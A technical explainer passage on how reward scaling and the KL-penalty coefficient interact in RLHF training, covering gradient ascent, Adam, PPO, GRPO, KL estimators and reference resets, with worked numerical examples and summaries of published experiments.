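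Mroueh proves that no training algorithm can beat the square-root limit if the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of some Gaussian. The σ in the limit is the standard deviation of that Gaussian, which may be larger than the reward's own. In the example at λ = 1, the reward's own standard deviation of 0.781 would give a limit of 0.628, slightly below the actual gain of 0.650. Mroueh's version for bounded rewards gives a safe limit of 0.804, because all three rewards are within 1 of the middle value.

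### Where the quadratic rule fails

A larger reward scale can at most push C's probability towards 1. The KL divergence then approaches but can't exceed −ln 0.2 = ln 5, or 1.609 nats. The gain can't exceed 1.3, the difference between C's reward and the reference average.

| λ | Actual gain | λσ² | Actual KL | λ²σ²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.305 | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.610 | 0.323 | 0.305 |
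| 2 | 1.064 | 1.220 | 0.915 | 1.220 |
| 4 | 1.272 | 2.440 | 1.468 | 4.880 |
| 8 | 1.299 | 4.880 | 1.605 | 19.520 |

The Gaussian formulas are fairly accurate up to λ = 1, but by λ = 8 the KL formula overestimates the divergence by a factor of 12. Doubling the reward from λ = 4 to λ = 8 increases the actual divergence by only 9%, because at λ = 4 C already has 97% of the probability and little variance remains.

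The frontier formula is much more accurate than the two formulas it came from. Calculated from the actual KL divergence, σ√(2 · KL) is within 8% of the actual gain in every row. The formulas for gain and KL both overshoot at large λ, but these errors largely cancel when λ is eliminated. A square-root relationship between reward and KL is therefore weak evidence that doubling the reward will quadruple the KL divergence.

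A policy over real responses can move much further from the reference model than a policy over these three. Yang and colleagues study a simplified language model that picks each token independently, with a reward that is a sum over tokens. The best policy then tilts every token's distribution in the same way, so the gain and the KL divergence both grow in proportion to length, whereas doubling a small reward quadruples the divergence. If A, B and C were tokens in a ten-token response, the optimum would be at 3.2 nats for λ = 1 and 9.2 nats for λ = 2, with a ceiling of 16.1.

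Even so, the KL coefficients developers use can be far too small for the quadratic rule. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 corresponds to λ = 50. If the reward spread for a prompt were 0.5 log odds, then under the Gaussian formulas the optimal policy would have a KL divergence of 312 nats from the reference model and an average reward 25 standard deviations above the reference model's. Nobody can check that a reward distribution stays Gaussian that far out, since responses with such high rewards would never appear in a sample. The formulas are therefore more useful for judging a small change in scale near the reference model than for predicting the final KL divergence at a low β.

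Heavy tails cause the opposite error, because the variance then grows with the tilt. In the earlier case of e⁻ᵗ tails, where the optimum exists only for λ below 1, if rewards start at zero, the gain is λ/(1 − λ) and the KL divergence is λ/(1 − λ) + ln(1 − λ). Doubling the reward so that λ goes from 0.45 to 0.9 raises the divergence from 0.22 to 6.7 nats, a factor of about thirty instead of four. The frontier is also steeper. For tails of this kind, Mroueh adds a term proportional to KL to the square-root limit, so at large divergences each further nat can keep adding about the same amount of reward.

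## In which training algorithms does the equivalence hold?

Multiplying both the reward and β by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but it may change the updates made during training. Some algorithms make exactly the same updates after the change, while others take a different path towards the same optimum. In the standard version of GRPO, a popular method for training reasoning models, multiplying the reward has no effect, so multiplying β by ten only makes the KL penalty ten times stronger.

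### Gradient ascent

The simplest training algorithm is gradient ascent. At each step it computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the objective rises with each of the model's parameters. It then multiplies the gradient by a fixed number, the learning rate, and adds the result to the parameters.

The objective for (c · r, β) is c times the objective for (r, β/c), so its gradient is also c times as large. With the same learning rate, a step from the same point is c times as long. Dividing the learning rate by c in the (c · r, β) run makes the two runs identical.

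The example with two responses shows how much this can matter. The reference model gives A and B equal probabilities, and A has the higher reward by r. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ, the log odds of A against B, which starts at 0. If p is the probability of A, the gradient is

p(1 − p)(r − βθ)

This is zero at θ = r/β, as the log-odds rule requires. With r = 1 and β = 0.2, A's probability at the optimum is 0.993. At a learning rate of 1, ten steps raise A's probability to 0.84. If the developer multiplies r and β by ten, the optimum stays the same, but ten steps raise A's probability to 0.98.

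A larger multiplier can leave the policy stuck far from the optimum. With r = 100 and β = 20, the first step takes θ from 0 to 25, well past the optimum of 5. At θ = 25, p(1 − p) is about 10⁻¹¹, so the gradient is nearly zero and the policy barely moves. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says more generally that very large advantages can make updates too aggressive and tiny ones can make updates vanish.

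### Adam

Developers of language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter. It keeps a running average m of the parameter's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Leaving aside a correction for the first steps, it changes the parameter by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient is c times as large, m grows by c and √v also grows by c. The step becomes

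learning rate × c · m / (c · √v + ε) = learning rate × m / (√v + ε/c)

So the multiplier changes the step size only because of ε. If ε is 10⁻⁵ and a parameter has a steady gradient of 10⁻³, multiplying the gradient by ten increases the step from 0.990 to 0.999 times the learning rate. If the gradient is only 10⁻⁵, the step grows much more, from 0.50 to 0.91 times the learning rate.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) gives some evidence that ε can matter. It describes a PyTorch reproduction of OpenAI's TensorFlow code for the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. With the same nominal ε, PyTorch's Adam uses a much smaller effective value than TensorFlow's early in training. At the first step, with Adam's usual settings, this has the same effect as multiplying every gradient by about 32.

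After two epochs of updates, PyTorch's version had made one token 1.8 times as probable as before, whereas the largest increase in the original was 1.2 times. PyTorch's updates also produced six times the approximate KL divergence. Copying TensorFlow's treatment of ε made the numbers nearly match. The difference had little effect on GPT-2's results but caused large spikes in KL divergence for the bigger GPT-2 XL. This test changed ε and not the reward, but the two changes are equivalent under the formula if nothing else normalises the gradient.

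Adam cancels only a factor that multiplies the whole gradient. If a developer multiplies the reward by ten and leaves β unchanged, only the reward's part of the gradient grows. The gradient then points in a different direction, and Adam moves the policy toward a different optimum.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, rescaled their reward models only after their experiments. They wrote that this likely had no impact on the reinforcement learning runs because Adam is insensitive to the scale of the loss, though they allowed for slight differences. They didn't test the claim, but it is reasonable for nearly all their runs, which had a KL coefficient of 0. In the one set of experiments where they varied the KL penalty, however, multiplying the reward before training would have changed λ.

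### PPO

PPO performs several calculations between the reward and the gradient. If a developer multiplies both the reward model's scores and β by ten, we can trace that factor through each calculation.

PPO implementations for RLHF commonly put the KL penalty inside the reward (*Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, 2026). Each token's reward is −β times the log of its probability ratio, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. Multiplying both β and the reward model's scores by ten therefore multiplies every token's reward by ten. If the predictions of the value network, which estimates future reward, also become ten times as large, every advantage does too.

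Most implementations then whiten the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. This cancels the factor of ten, so the policy receives exactly the same update as before. PPO's limit on probability changes doesn't change this, because it applies to the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, not the reward. Whitening also makes the change of learning rate unnecessary under plain gradient ascent.

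Multiplying the reward by ten while keeping β fixed still has an effect after whitening. The score's contribution to each advantage becomes ten times as large relative to the KL penalty's, and whitening preserves that ratio because it divides the whole advantage by one number.

By the same reasoning, a developer can replace reward normalisation with a change to β. Suppose the code subtracts a fixed mean from the scores and divides them by a fixed standard deviation s before adding the KL penalty. The value network learns to predict the constant shift, which leaves r/s − β · KL to maximise. Multiplying by s gives r − βs · KL. If s is 2.5, a coefficient of 0.05 on normalised scores is therefore equivalent to 0.125 on raw ones.

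This argument is weakest for the value network, which has to learn predictions ten times as large. Its loss, the squared prediction error, grows by a factor of 100. If the network shares parameters with the policy, the value loss will dominate their updates unless the developer divides its coefficient by 100. If it is separate and has its own Adam optimiser, the factor of 100 cancels, but the network still needs more steps to reach the larger predictions. Until it does, the advantages are less accurate and the policy's updates differ.

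*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) starts the value network as a copy of the reward model. If a developer multiplied the reward model's output by ten without changing the copy, the value network's first predictions would be ten times too small.

OpenAI's 2019 code also whitens the rewards of individual tokens. As Hugging Face describes it, the code does this after adding the KL penalty, so it divides the score and the penalty by the same number. But it then adds the original mean back:

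whitened reward = (reward − mean) / standard deviation + mean

Multiplying rewards and β by ten leaves the fraction unchanged but makes the last term ten times as large. The 2019 code generated responses of a fixed length, so the larger term added the same total to every response and did no harm. If responses vary in length, the larger term changes the reward for each extra token.

Suppose a typical response has 100 tokens and receives a score of 1 on the last one, and ignore the KL penalty. The mean token reward is 0.01 and the standard deviation is about 0.1. After whitening, the last token's reward is about 10 and each of the others is about −0.09. Adding 50 tokens to an answer therefore lowers its total reward by about 4.5, almost half the last token's reward. With rewards ten times as large, the amount subtracted per token shrinks to 0.0005 and the pressure towards short answers almost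 disappears.

### Clipping and other fixed limits

Any fixed number in units of reward also breaks the equivalence, unless the developer rescales it too. Suppose the code clips scores at 5. Scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 pass through unchanged. Multiplied by ten, they become 2, 4 and 8, and the code cuts the 8 to 5. The best response now leads the next one by 1 instead of 4, and changing β can't restore the original proportions between the scores.

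Many versions of PPO also limit how far the value network's predictions can move in each round. If the limit stays at 0.2 and the rewards become ten times as large, the network may need ten times as many rounds to reach accurate predictions.

Gradient clipping can break the equivalence because it shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length. Suppose the maximum is 1 and two batches have gradients of length 0.5 and 0.05. Multiplying the reward and the KL coefficient by ten would make them 5 and 0.5, but clipping shortens the first to 1. Adam can't correct this, because one gradient has doubled while the other has grown tenfold, and Adam only cancels a factor common to all gradients. Whitening the advantages prevents this for the policy's gradient, unless the code clips it together with the value network's.

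Hard-coded rewards are easy to overlook when rescaling. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the required range of tokens. They normalised the other scores to a standard deviation of 1, so breaking the rule was as bad as scoring one standard deviation below average. If a developer multiplied only the reward model's scores by ten, the penalty would shrink to a tenth of a standard deviation, and the policy could get a higher reward by breaking the rule than by writing a slightly below-average continuation.

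Zheng and colleagues compared several of these techniques in 2023, using a policy with 7 billion parameters. They ran most of the comparisons on a subset of their Chinese data and stopped before reaching the best results, so their findings are mainly about stability. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference to training. Adam alone could explain this if the runs had no KL penalty, which the paper introduces only in its next set of experiments.

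Normalising and clipping the rewards helped stability for a time. Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher scores, but higher scores didn't reliably mean better answers in human evaluation. A KL coefficient of 0.05 kept training stable for longer. Zheng and colleagues contrasted this with Anthropic's coefficient of 0.001, which had shown no significant effect, but the two coefficients can't be compared without knowing the reward scales.

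PPO-max normalises and clips the scores using a record of their past mean and variance, then adds the KL penalty. Unlike in the 2019 code, a constant multiplier on the raw scores cancels before the penalty is added, so it has no effect on λ. β is therefore measured in standard deviations of reward per nat.

### GRPO and group normalisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, has no value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. As Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, set it out, the advantage of response i is

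Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, with its own coefficient β. If a group has rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.816, so the advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rewards of 0, 10 and 20 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 10. This happens before the loss combines the advantages with the penalty, so multiplying the rewards by a constant changes neither the optimum nor the course of training.

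*ViRA* (2026) proves that the cancellation holds even if each group has its own constant shift and multiplier. In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, no single β could undo multipliers that differ between groups.

The cancellation is exact only if the code divides by the standard deviation alone, but implementations often add a small ε to the denominator. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that this multiplies the advantages by σ_g/(σ_g + ε), where σ_g is the group's standard deviation. Multiplying the rewards by a constant then matters only for groups whose standard deviation is comparable to ε.

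Vojnovic and Yun show that when GRPO's groups are very large, the reward part of its objective becomes the improvement in expected reward divided by the reward's standard deviation under the current policy. The KL coefficient β is therefore measured in standard deviations of reward, and the equivalent coefficient in the original reward units is β times the current standard deviation.

Group normalisation changes how far the policy moves on different prompts. With Gaussian rewards and an exact KL penalty, the tilt strength λ becomes 1/(βσ), so the divergence λ²σ²/2 becomes 1/(2β²), which doesn't depend on the reward spread σ. In an earlier example with λ = 2, the policy moved by 0.5 nats on a prompt with a spread of 0.5 and by 4.5 nats on one with a spread of 1.5. With group normalisation and β = 0.5, it would move by 2 nats on both.

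If the rewards aren't Gaussian, their standard deviation can change during training, and dividing by it can then change the policy further. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, a β of 0.5 gives a tilt strength λ of 2 and puts 80% of the probability on C. The reward's standard deviation under that policy is 0.504. Dividing the rewards by it increases the target tilt strength to 1/(0.5 × 0.504), or almost 4. At λ = 4, the standard deviation is only 0.171, which raises the target to 11.7. With very large groups, this continues until C has all the probability.

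Groups used in practice are small enough to limit the effect. *ViRA* notes that if one response in a group of N scores below the others and the others tie, its advantage is −√(N − 1), however small the gap. In a group of eight this is about −2.65, so the pressure against A and B is bounded. If all eight responses are C, the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty acts.

In a group of two, the better response always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so only the order of the two rewards matters, as Vojnovic and Yun point out. Passing the rewards through a logistic function would therefore change nothing, whereas in ordinary RLHF no change to β could undo its effect.

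### When the ratio matters again

The equivalence holds again if the developer subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402* uses this version and adds the KL penalty to the centred advantages. Its examples use rewards of 0 and 1, and it suggests a starting coefficient of 0.05. If a developer used rewards of 0 and 10 instead, the equivalent coefficient would be 0.5.

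Thinking Machines does not divide by the standard deviation because doing so gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, where most responses get the same reward. Reward models raise a related problem. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages, even though the responses in the second differ much less in quality.

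That paper's default method subtracts the mean and multiplies the result by 6. In a comparison, it improved faster than standard normalisation and reached a higher peak reward. If the loss also has a separate KL term, the factor of 6 is a reward multiplier and has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 6.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry-style model. It explains that small differences between scores may be mostly noise, which normalisation enlarges. With sparse, noise-free rewards, the division made little difference. *Magistral* (2025) similarly reports no significant difference between normalising over a group, normalising over a minibatch and not normalising. The case against the division is therefore stronger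 for learned reward models than for automatic checks of correct answers.

The rule also holds if the developer keeps the division but subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before dividing. Multiplying the scores and β by ten then makes every penalised reward in the group ten times as large, and the division removes the common factor. Multiplying only the scores by ten makes them larger relative to the penalty before the division, so λ increases.

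Under this arrangement, updates don't become smaller on their own as the policy approaches the optimum, so the developer has to reduce the learning rate. At the optimum, every response to a prompt has the same penalised reward because the penalty offsets any difference in score. The spread within each group therefore shrinks as the policy gets closer, but dividing by that spread scales the remaining differences back up to standard size. Whitening the advantages in PPO has the same effect.

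### Different estimates of the penalty

Training code estimates the KL penalty from sampled tokens, and two implementations with the same β can impose different penalties. Let ℓ be the log of a token's probability under the policy minus its log probability under the reference. Three common estimators are

K1 = ℓ

K2 = ℓ²/2

K3 = ℓ + π_ref/π − 1

K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence over the policy's own samples. Developers often prefer K3 because it usually varies less from sample to sample. But the divergence affects training only through its gradient, and an accurate estimate of one doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the other.

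*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compares the methods by how strongly each one pushes a sampled response's probability back down. A negative value means the method pushes the probability up. For simplicity, the paper treats the whole response as a single choice.

| Implementation | Strength of the push | Response 20 times as probable as in the reference | Response a tenth as probable |
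|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward, or K2 in the loss | ln(π/π_ref) | 3.00 | −2.30 |
| K3 in the loss | 1 − π_ref/π | 0.95 | −9.00 |
| K1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row gives the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy. When K1 is in the loss, its gradient weights every response equally and averages to zero, so it imposes no penalty at any β. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter math model this way at β = 0.5 and found almost no difference from training without a penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried coefficients from 0.05 to 1 on two larger models. Several runs became unstable, probably because the term still adds noise to each update.

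GRPO puts the K3 estimator in the loss. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that this gives the gradient of the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped. Vojnovic and Yun recover the usual objective only after changing the penalty and removing the division by the standard deviation. Their analysis contradicts Dymetman (2026), who writes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO optimises exactly the usual objective.

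The choice of estimator doesn't by itself break the ratio rule. Without normalisation, each update is a reward term plus β times a term that doesn't contain the reward, so multiplying the reward and β by ten multiplies the whole update by ten. But the same ratio can lead to a different policy if changing the estimator swaps the two distributions in the penalty, because that changes the optimum. A coefficient tuned for K1 in the reward therefore may not suit K3 in the loss, even at the same reward scale.

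Shah and colleagues tested how much these choices matter for mathematical reasoning. They computed each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other responses to the prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation. Training with K1 in the reward was stable and produced better models, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. Training with K3 was also stable when the penalty was in the loss but collapsed when it was in the reward, so the placement of the penalty affected the outcome as well as the meaning of β.

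### Training without a KL penalty

If the KL coefficient β is 0, the reward's scale can't affect the optimum, but it can still affect training through the optimiser. Rescaling the reward changes the length of each step under plain gradient ascent, has almost no effect under Adam, and has no effect if the code normalises the advantages.

The optimiser matters more when several responses tie for the highest reward, as all correct answers do if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The objective then doesn't determine how probability is divided among them, so the division depends on the training path.

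Suppose A is wrong while B and C are correct, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A very small positive β would keep B and C in their original ratio of 1.5 to 1. With β = 0, the ratio depends on the path training takes. If each response has its own adjustable log weight and the rewards are 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, one step of gradient ascent at a learning rate of 1 changes the ratio to 1.58, because B is more common and gets a larger update. With rewards of 10 and 0, the same step changes it to 2.47. Changing the reward scale doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it can affect which of them training approaches.

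For PPO without a KL penalty, the policy's distance from the reference model depends largely on the length of training. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO's limit on each round of updates greatly slowed this growth, and that limit doesn't depend on the reward scale either.

### Multiplying the reward by ten

The middle column of the table shows the effect of multiplying only the reward model's scores by ten. The last column shows the effect of multiplying both the scores and β by ten.

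| Setup | Scores × 10 | Scores × 10 and β × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | λ × 10 | Same optimum, and the same path after dividing the learning rate by ten |
| Adam with a KL penalty | λ × 10 | Same optimum and nearly the same path |
| PPO with KL in the reward and whitened advantages | λ × 10 | Same policy updates, once the value network has adjusted |
| PPO with a fixed limit on scores | λ × 10, with smaller gaps between high scores | Same optimum only after multiplying the limit by ten |
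| PPO-max, which normalises scores before adding KL | No lasting effect | Penalty ten times as strong |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation and KL in the loss | No effect, apart from ε | Penalty ten times as strong |
| Group normalisation after subtracting KL from the reward | λ × 10 | Same updates, apart from ε |
| Group mean subtracted, no division | λ × 10 | Same optimum, and nearly the same path with Adam |
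| No KL penalty (β = 0) | Same set of optima; any effect comes through the optimiser | Same as the middle column, since β stays at 0 |

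## How close do trained models come to the predicted optimum?

The formula for π* describes a policy that can represent any distribution and is trained until it converges, but real runs stop after a fixed number of updates. In the few experiments that measure the difference between trained policies and π*, the policies move in roughly the predicted direction, but often by much less than their β implies.

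### Measuring the shortfall

Dymetman's identity gives the shortfall, the amount by which a policy's objective is below the best possible:

highest possible objective − objective of π = β · KL(π, π*)

Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, start from the penalised reward of a single response, r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). For any policy,

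penalised reward = β ln(π*(y | x) / π(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

Averaging both sides over the policy's own responses gives the shortfall identity.

In the example with two responses, rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.2, ten steps of gradient ascent raised A's probability to 0.84, compared with 0.993 at the optimum. That policy's KL divergence from the optimum is 0.36 nats, so its objective is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 below the maximum. The penalised rewards are 0.896 for A and 0.230 for B. Dividing the gap of 0.666 by β gives 3.33, which is the remaining rise in the log odds of A against B, from 1.67 to 5.

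A developer can run the same check on a real model by comparing two responses to the same prompt, which cancels the unknown normalising constant Z. If responses with higher rewards still have higher penalised rewards, the policy hasn't moved far enough toward the predicted optimum.

The objective is much less sensitive to a policy's distance from the optimum when β is small. At β = 0.02, a policy 50 nats from the optimum has an objective value only one reward unit lower.

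### PPO against the best possible curve

Ziegler and colleagues could compare trained policies with the optimum because they could compute the reward exactly. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log odds that a text was positive as the reward. They then used PPO to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write 24-token continuations of book excerpts.

To estimate the optimal policy's reward, they sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β). Repeating this for different values of β traced out the reward–KL frontier. After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the PPO runs were still significantly below the frontier, but more training largely closed the gap.

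Estimating the optimum from reference samples only works fairly close to the reference model. With Gaussian rewards, only about one reference sample in 32,000 scores as high as the optimal policy's average at a KL divergence of 8 nats, and about one in a billion does at 18 nats. Ziegler's policies kept gaining reward at larger divergences, but the team couldn't draw enough samples to estimate the optimum there.

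A policy can also lie on the frontier and still be far from the optimum for its β, since the frontier doesn't depend on β. Let π_same be the tilted policy with the same expected reward as π. Dymetman's identities then give

KL(π, π*) = KL(π, π_same) + KL(π_same, π*)

The first term on the right is zero if π is on the frontier. The second measures how far π still is from the optimum along the frontier.

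The earlier policy that gave C half the time and otherwise sampled from the reference model was 0.0591 nats from the tilted policy at λ = 1. If β were 0.5, the optimum would be at λ = 2, and the policy would be 0.0591 + 0.2355 = 0.2946 nats from it. Four-fifths of that distance would remain even if the policy were on the frontier. Ziegler's comparison shows how efficiently PPO turned divergence into reward, but not whether each run reached the optimal divergence for its β.

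Ziegler's team reported that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. This suggests that some runs didn't reach the predicted optimum. Runs with the same β, reward model and reference model have the same optimum, so they would have had the same divergence if they had all reached it. The team responded by adjusting β during training to hold the divergence at a target.

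The objective is flat near its optimum, which helps explain the variation. For a Gaussian reward with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.25, the optimum is at λ = 4, where the divergence is 8 nats. A run that ended at λ = 3 would have a divergence of 4.5 nats, and one that ended at λ = 5 would have a divergence of 12.5 nats, but both would achieve 94% of the possible improvement in the objective. Noise in training could easily leave two runs that far apart.

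### An experiment with countable responses

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, made the predictions easier to check by reducing each response to a choice from a short list. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on two separate tasks. In one, the model chose which of seven tests of an office assistant's safety to run next. In the other, it chose which of four steps to take next in checking a physics solution. Each option had a fixed reward, mostly between 0 and 1, which the prompt didn't reveal.

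Because there were so few options, Song and Zhu could estimate every probability directly by sampling 4,096 answers for each starting point. They put the K1 penalty in the reward and didn't divide the advantages by their standard deviation, so the ratio of reward to KL coefficient should determine the optimum.

The relative penalty, 1/λ, is defined as the KL coefficient divided by the reward scale. Every run used a reward scale of 1, so the experiments tested the formula for the optimum but not the effect of rescaling the reward.

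Song and Zhu trained for eight rounds of four updates each, with a KL coefficient β of 0.375. They reset the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, so m fully converged rounds would have been equivalent to a single round with β = 0.375/m. They call 0.375/m the nominal value of β.

They then worked out which β the policy had actually reached. For two policies tilted from the same reference by the same reward,

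KL(π₁, π₂) + KL(π₂, π₁) = (λ₂ − λ₁) × (expected reward of π₂ − expected reward of π₁)

In the three-response example, the optimal policies at λ = 1 and λ = 2 have expected rewards of 1.350 and 1.764. The KL divergences between the two policies, one in each direction, add up to 0.414. Dividing this sum by the difference in expected reward, also 0.414, gives 1, which is the difference in λ. Song and Zhu applied this calculation to pairs of rounds and fitted one factor per task.

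The effective β was 3.04 times the nominal value for the safety task and 3.45 times for the physics task. After eight rounds the nominal β was 0.047, but the policies behaved as if it were about 0.14 for safety and 0.16 for physics. Their tilt strength (1/β) was therefore about 7 and 6 instead of 21.

Song and Zhu used the initial model's probabilities and the effective β to predict how much each option's probability would change. Predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.76 for the safety task and 0.89 for the physics task, so the predictions account for about 58% and 79% of the variance. Because the effective β came from the trained models, these correlations test how probability moved between options, not how far the policy moved overall.

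Sampling error probably explains little of the rest of the gap. With 4,096 samples, the standard error on a probability of one in seven is about half a percentage point. A more likely reason is that the formula treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Song and Zhu trained only a small set of added weights, which further limited the distributions the policy could reach.

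### Why the effective β is too high

A round at a KL coefficient of 0.375 should add 1/0.375 = 2.67 to the tilt strength, but it added only about 0.88, which is smaller by a factor of 3.04. Song and Zhu attribute the difference to the limited number of updates and samples. They varied the training in two ways, and the results support this explanation.

In one set of runs they tried eight KL coefficients from 0.2 to 5. The factor was close to 1 for coefficients of 1.5 and above, but not for smaller ones. This fits their explanation, since at 1.5 a full round needs to add only 0.67 to the tilt strength. In the other set they kept the coefficient at 0.375 and trained more in each round. The change per round grew with the product of the learning rate and the number of updates, and the factor fell to about 1 when that product was eight times its original value.

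The policy starts equal to the reference, where the KL penalty has no gradient, so the first step is the same for every β. The penalty slows the policy only in later steps. Lowering β therefore moves the optimum further from the reference without making the early steps much longer. The table shows the two-response example after ten steps at a learning rate of 1, with rewards of 1 and 0.

| β | Log odds of A at the optimum | Log odds after ten steps | Effective β | Effective β divided by β |
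|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1.88 | 0.53 | 27 |

Cutting β from 0.2 to 0.02 moves the optimum ten times as far away, to log odds of 50, but barely changes the policy after ten steps. Multiplying the rewards by ten and leaving β at 0.2 would give the same optimum, but each step would be longer, and the log odds would reach 4.6. Adam would remove most of this difference.

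More training helps only if the updates lead to the optimal policy, π*. In a small numerical example by Tang and colleagues, where the training responses come from the reference model instead of the current policy, the usual policy gradient with a KL penalty generally failed to reach π*. Their own method reached it by minimising the variance of the penalised reward across responses to the same prompt, since that variance is zero only at π*.

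### Resetting the reference

Dividing β by the number of rounds, as Song and Zhu did, has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the reward by that number. A run that keeps resetting its reference policy therefore has no fixed optimum. β limits how far the policy can move in each round, but where it ends up also depends on the number of rounds.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested this equivalence on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. A larger reward model provided the gold reward, which stood in for true quality. It also labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model. The policy learned to maximise the smaller model's score, the proxy reward.

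One run used a constant β of 0.06. Another used a β of 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, so its nominal β should have reached 0.06 after five rounds. The paper compares the runs at step 1,200, after the sixth round, when the nominal β was 0.05. The mismatch is small for such a loose comparison, since the paper describes the proxy rewards only as "relatively similar".

Since the gold reward was significantly higher with resets, the two runs can't have reached the same optimum. For this model, resets also did better than any constant β the paper tried. A gold-model judge preferred the policy's summaries to the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a tuned constant β. Resets also did clearly better for two of the other three models, and the results were almost equal for the third.

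Lowering β in stages worked better than keeping it constant, but not as well as resetting the reference model. The paper tested this by keeping the original reference and using β/i in round i, which gives each round the same nominal optimum as resetting. Researchers had originally proposed resets to stop the KL penalty from overwhelming the reward late in training, but this result suggests that resets also help in some other way.

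The paper's explanation is that long rounds lead the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to its parameters have little effect on the reward and the reward model is more accurate. Late in each round, the gradient's size, the sensitivity to parameter changes and the reward model's error fell together. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish that flatness caused the improvement.

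The form of the penalty may also have contributed. The experiments put the KL term in the loss and used the training library's standard estimator. If that estimator was K3, as is usual for GRPO, its gradient was that of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, and the rule for resets no longer holds exactly. With the swapped penalty, two rounds at β = 0.4 in the two-response example give A a probability of 0.952, while one round at β = 0.2 gives 0.910. The two runs may therefore have had different optima even in theory.

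Resets did less well on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. The smallest model's win rate was 17.4% with resets and 16.9% with an ordinary KL penalty, but the largest model's was 49.2% with resets and 52.8% with the penalty. So these results don't show that resets are better in general, and we can't tell from the formula for the optimum which way of approaching it will produce the better model.

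### A prediction of 1,250 nats

For a Gaussian reward with a standard deviation of 1, a β of 0.02 gives λ = 50 and an optimum 50²/2 = 1,250 nats from the reference model. Ziegler's team, who normalised their reward models to a variance of 1, aimed for 6 nats when training for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. The team chose these targets, so they don't show where a β of 0.02 would lead. Under the Gaussian formula, an optimum at 10 nats requires a β of 0.22. For summarisation, the team fixed β at 0.1 on one dataset and 0.03 on another, which would put the optima at 50 and 556 nats respectively.

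Normalisation explains some of the gap. Ziegler's team set the variance to 1 over all prompts and responses together, so the variance among responses to one prompt was smaller. If half the total came from differences between prompts, the prediction for β = 0.02 would fall to 625 nats. It would fall to 10 only if those differences made up more than 99% of the variance, which is hard to believe.

Another possibility is that the rewards stop following a Gaussian distribution. At 1,250 nats, the average response would score 50 standard deviations above the reference mean. A Gaussian has only about 10⁻⁵⁴⁵ of its probability above that point, while GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹¹³ continuations of 24 tokens. The reward would almost certainly reach its maximum long before that point, and the divergence would stop growing. The limit is much higher for long responses. Over 1,000 tokens, 1,250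 nats is 1.25 nats per token, so a typical token is about 3.5 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. Song and Zhu's factor of about three would reduce the Gaussian prediction from 1,250 nats to about 140, because the divergence is proportional to the square of λ. Reducing it to 10 nats would take a factor of 11. They didn't test coefficients below 0.2, but the factor of 27 in the two-response example suggests that a factor of 11 is possible at a coefficient of 0.02.

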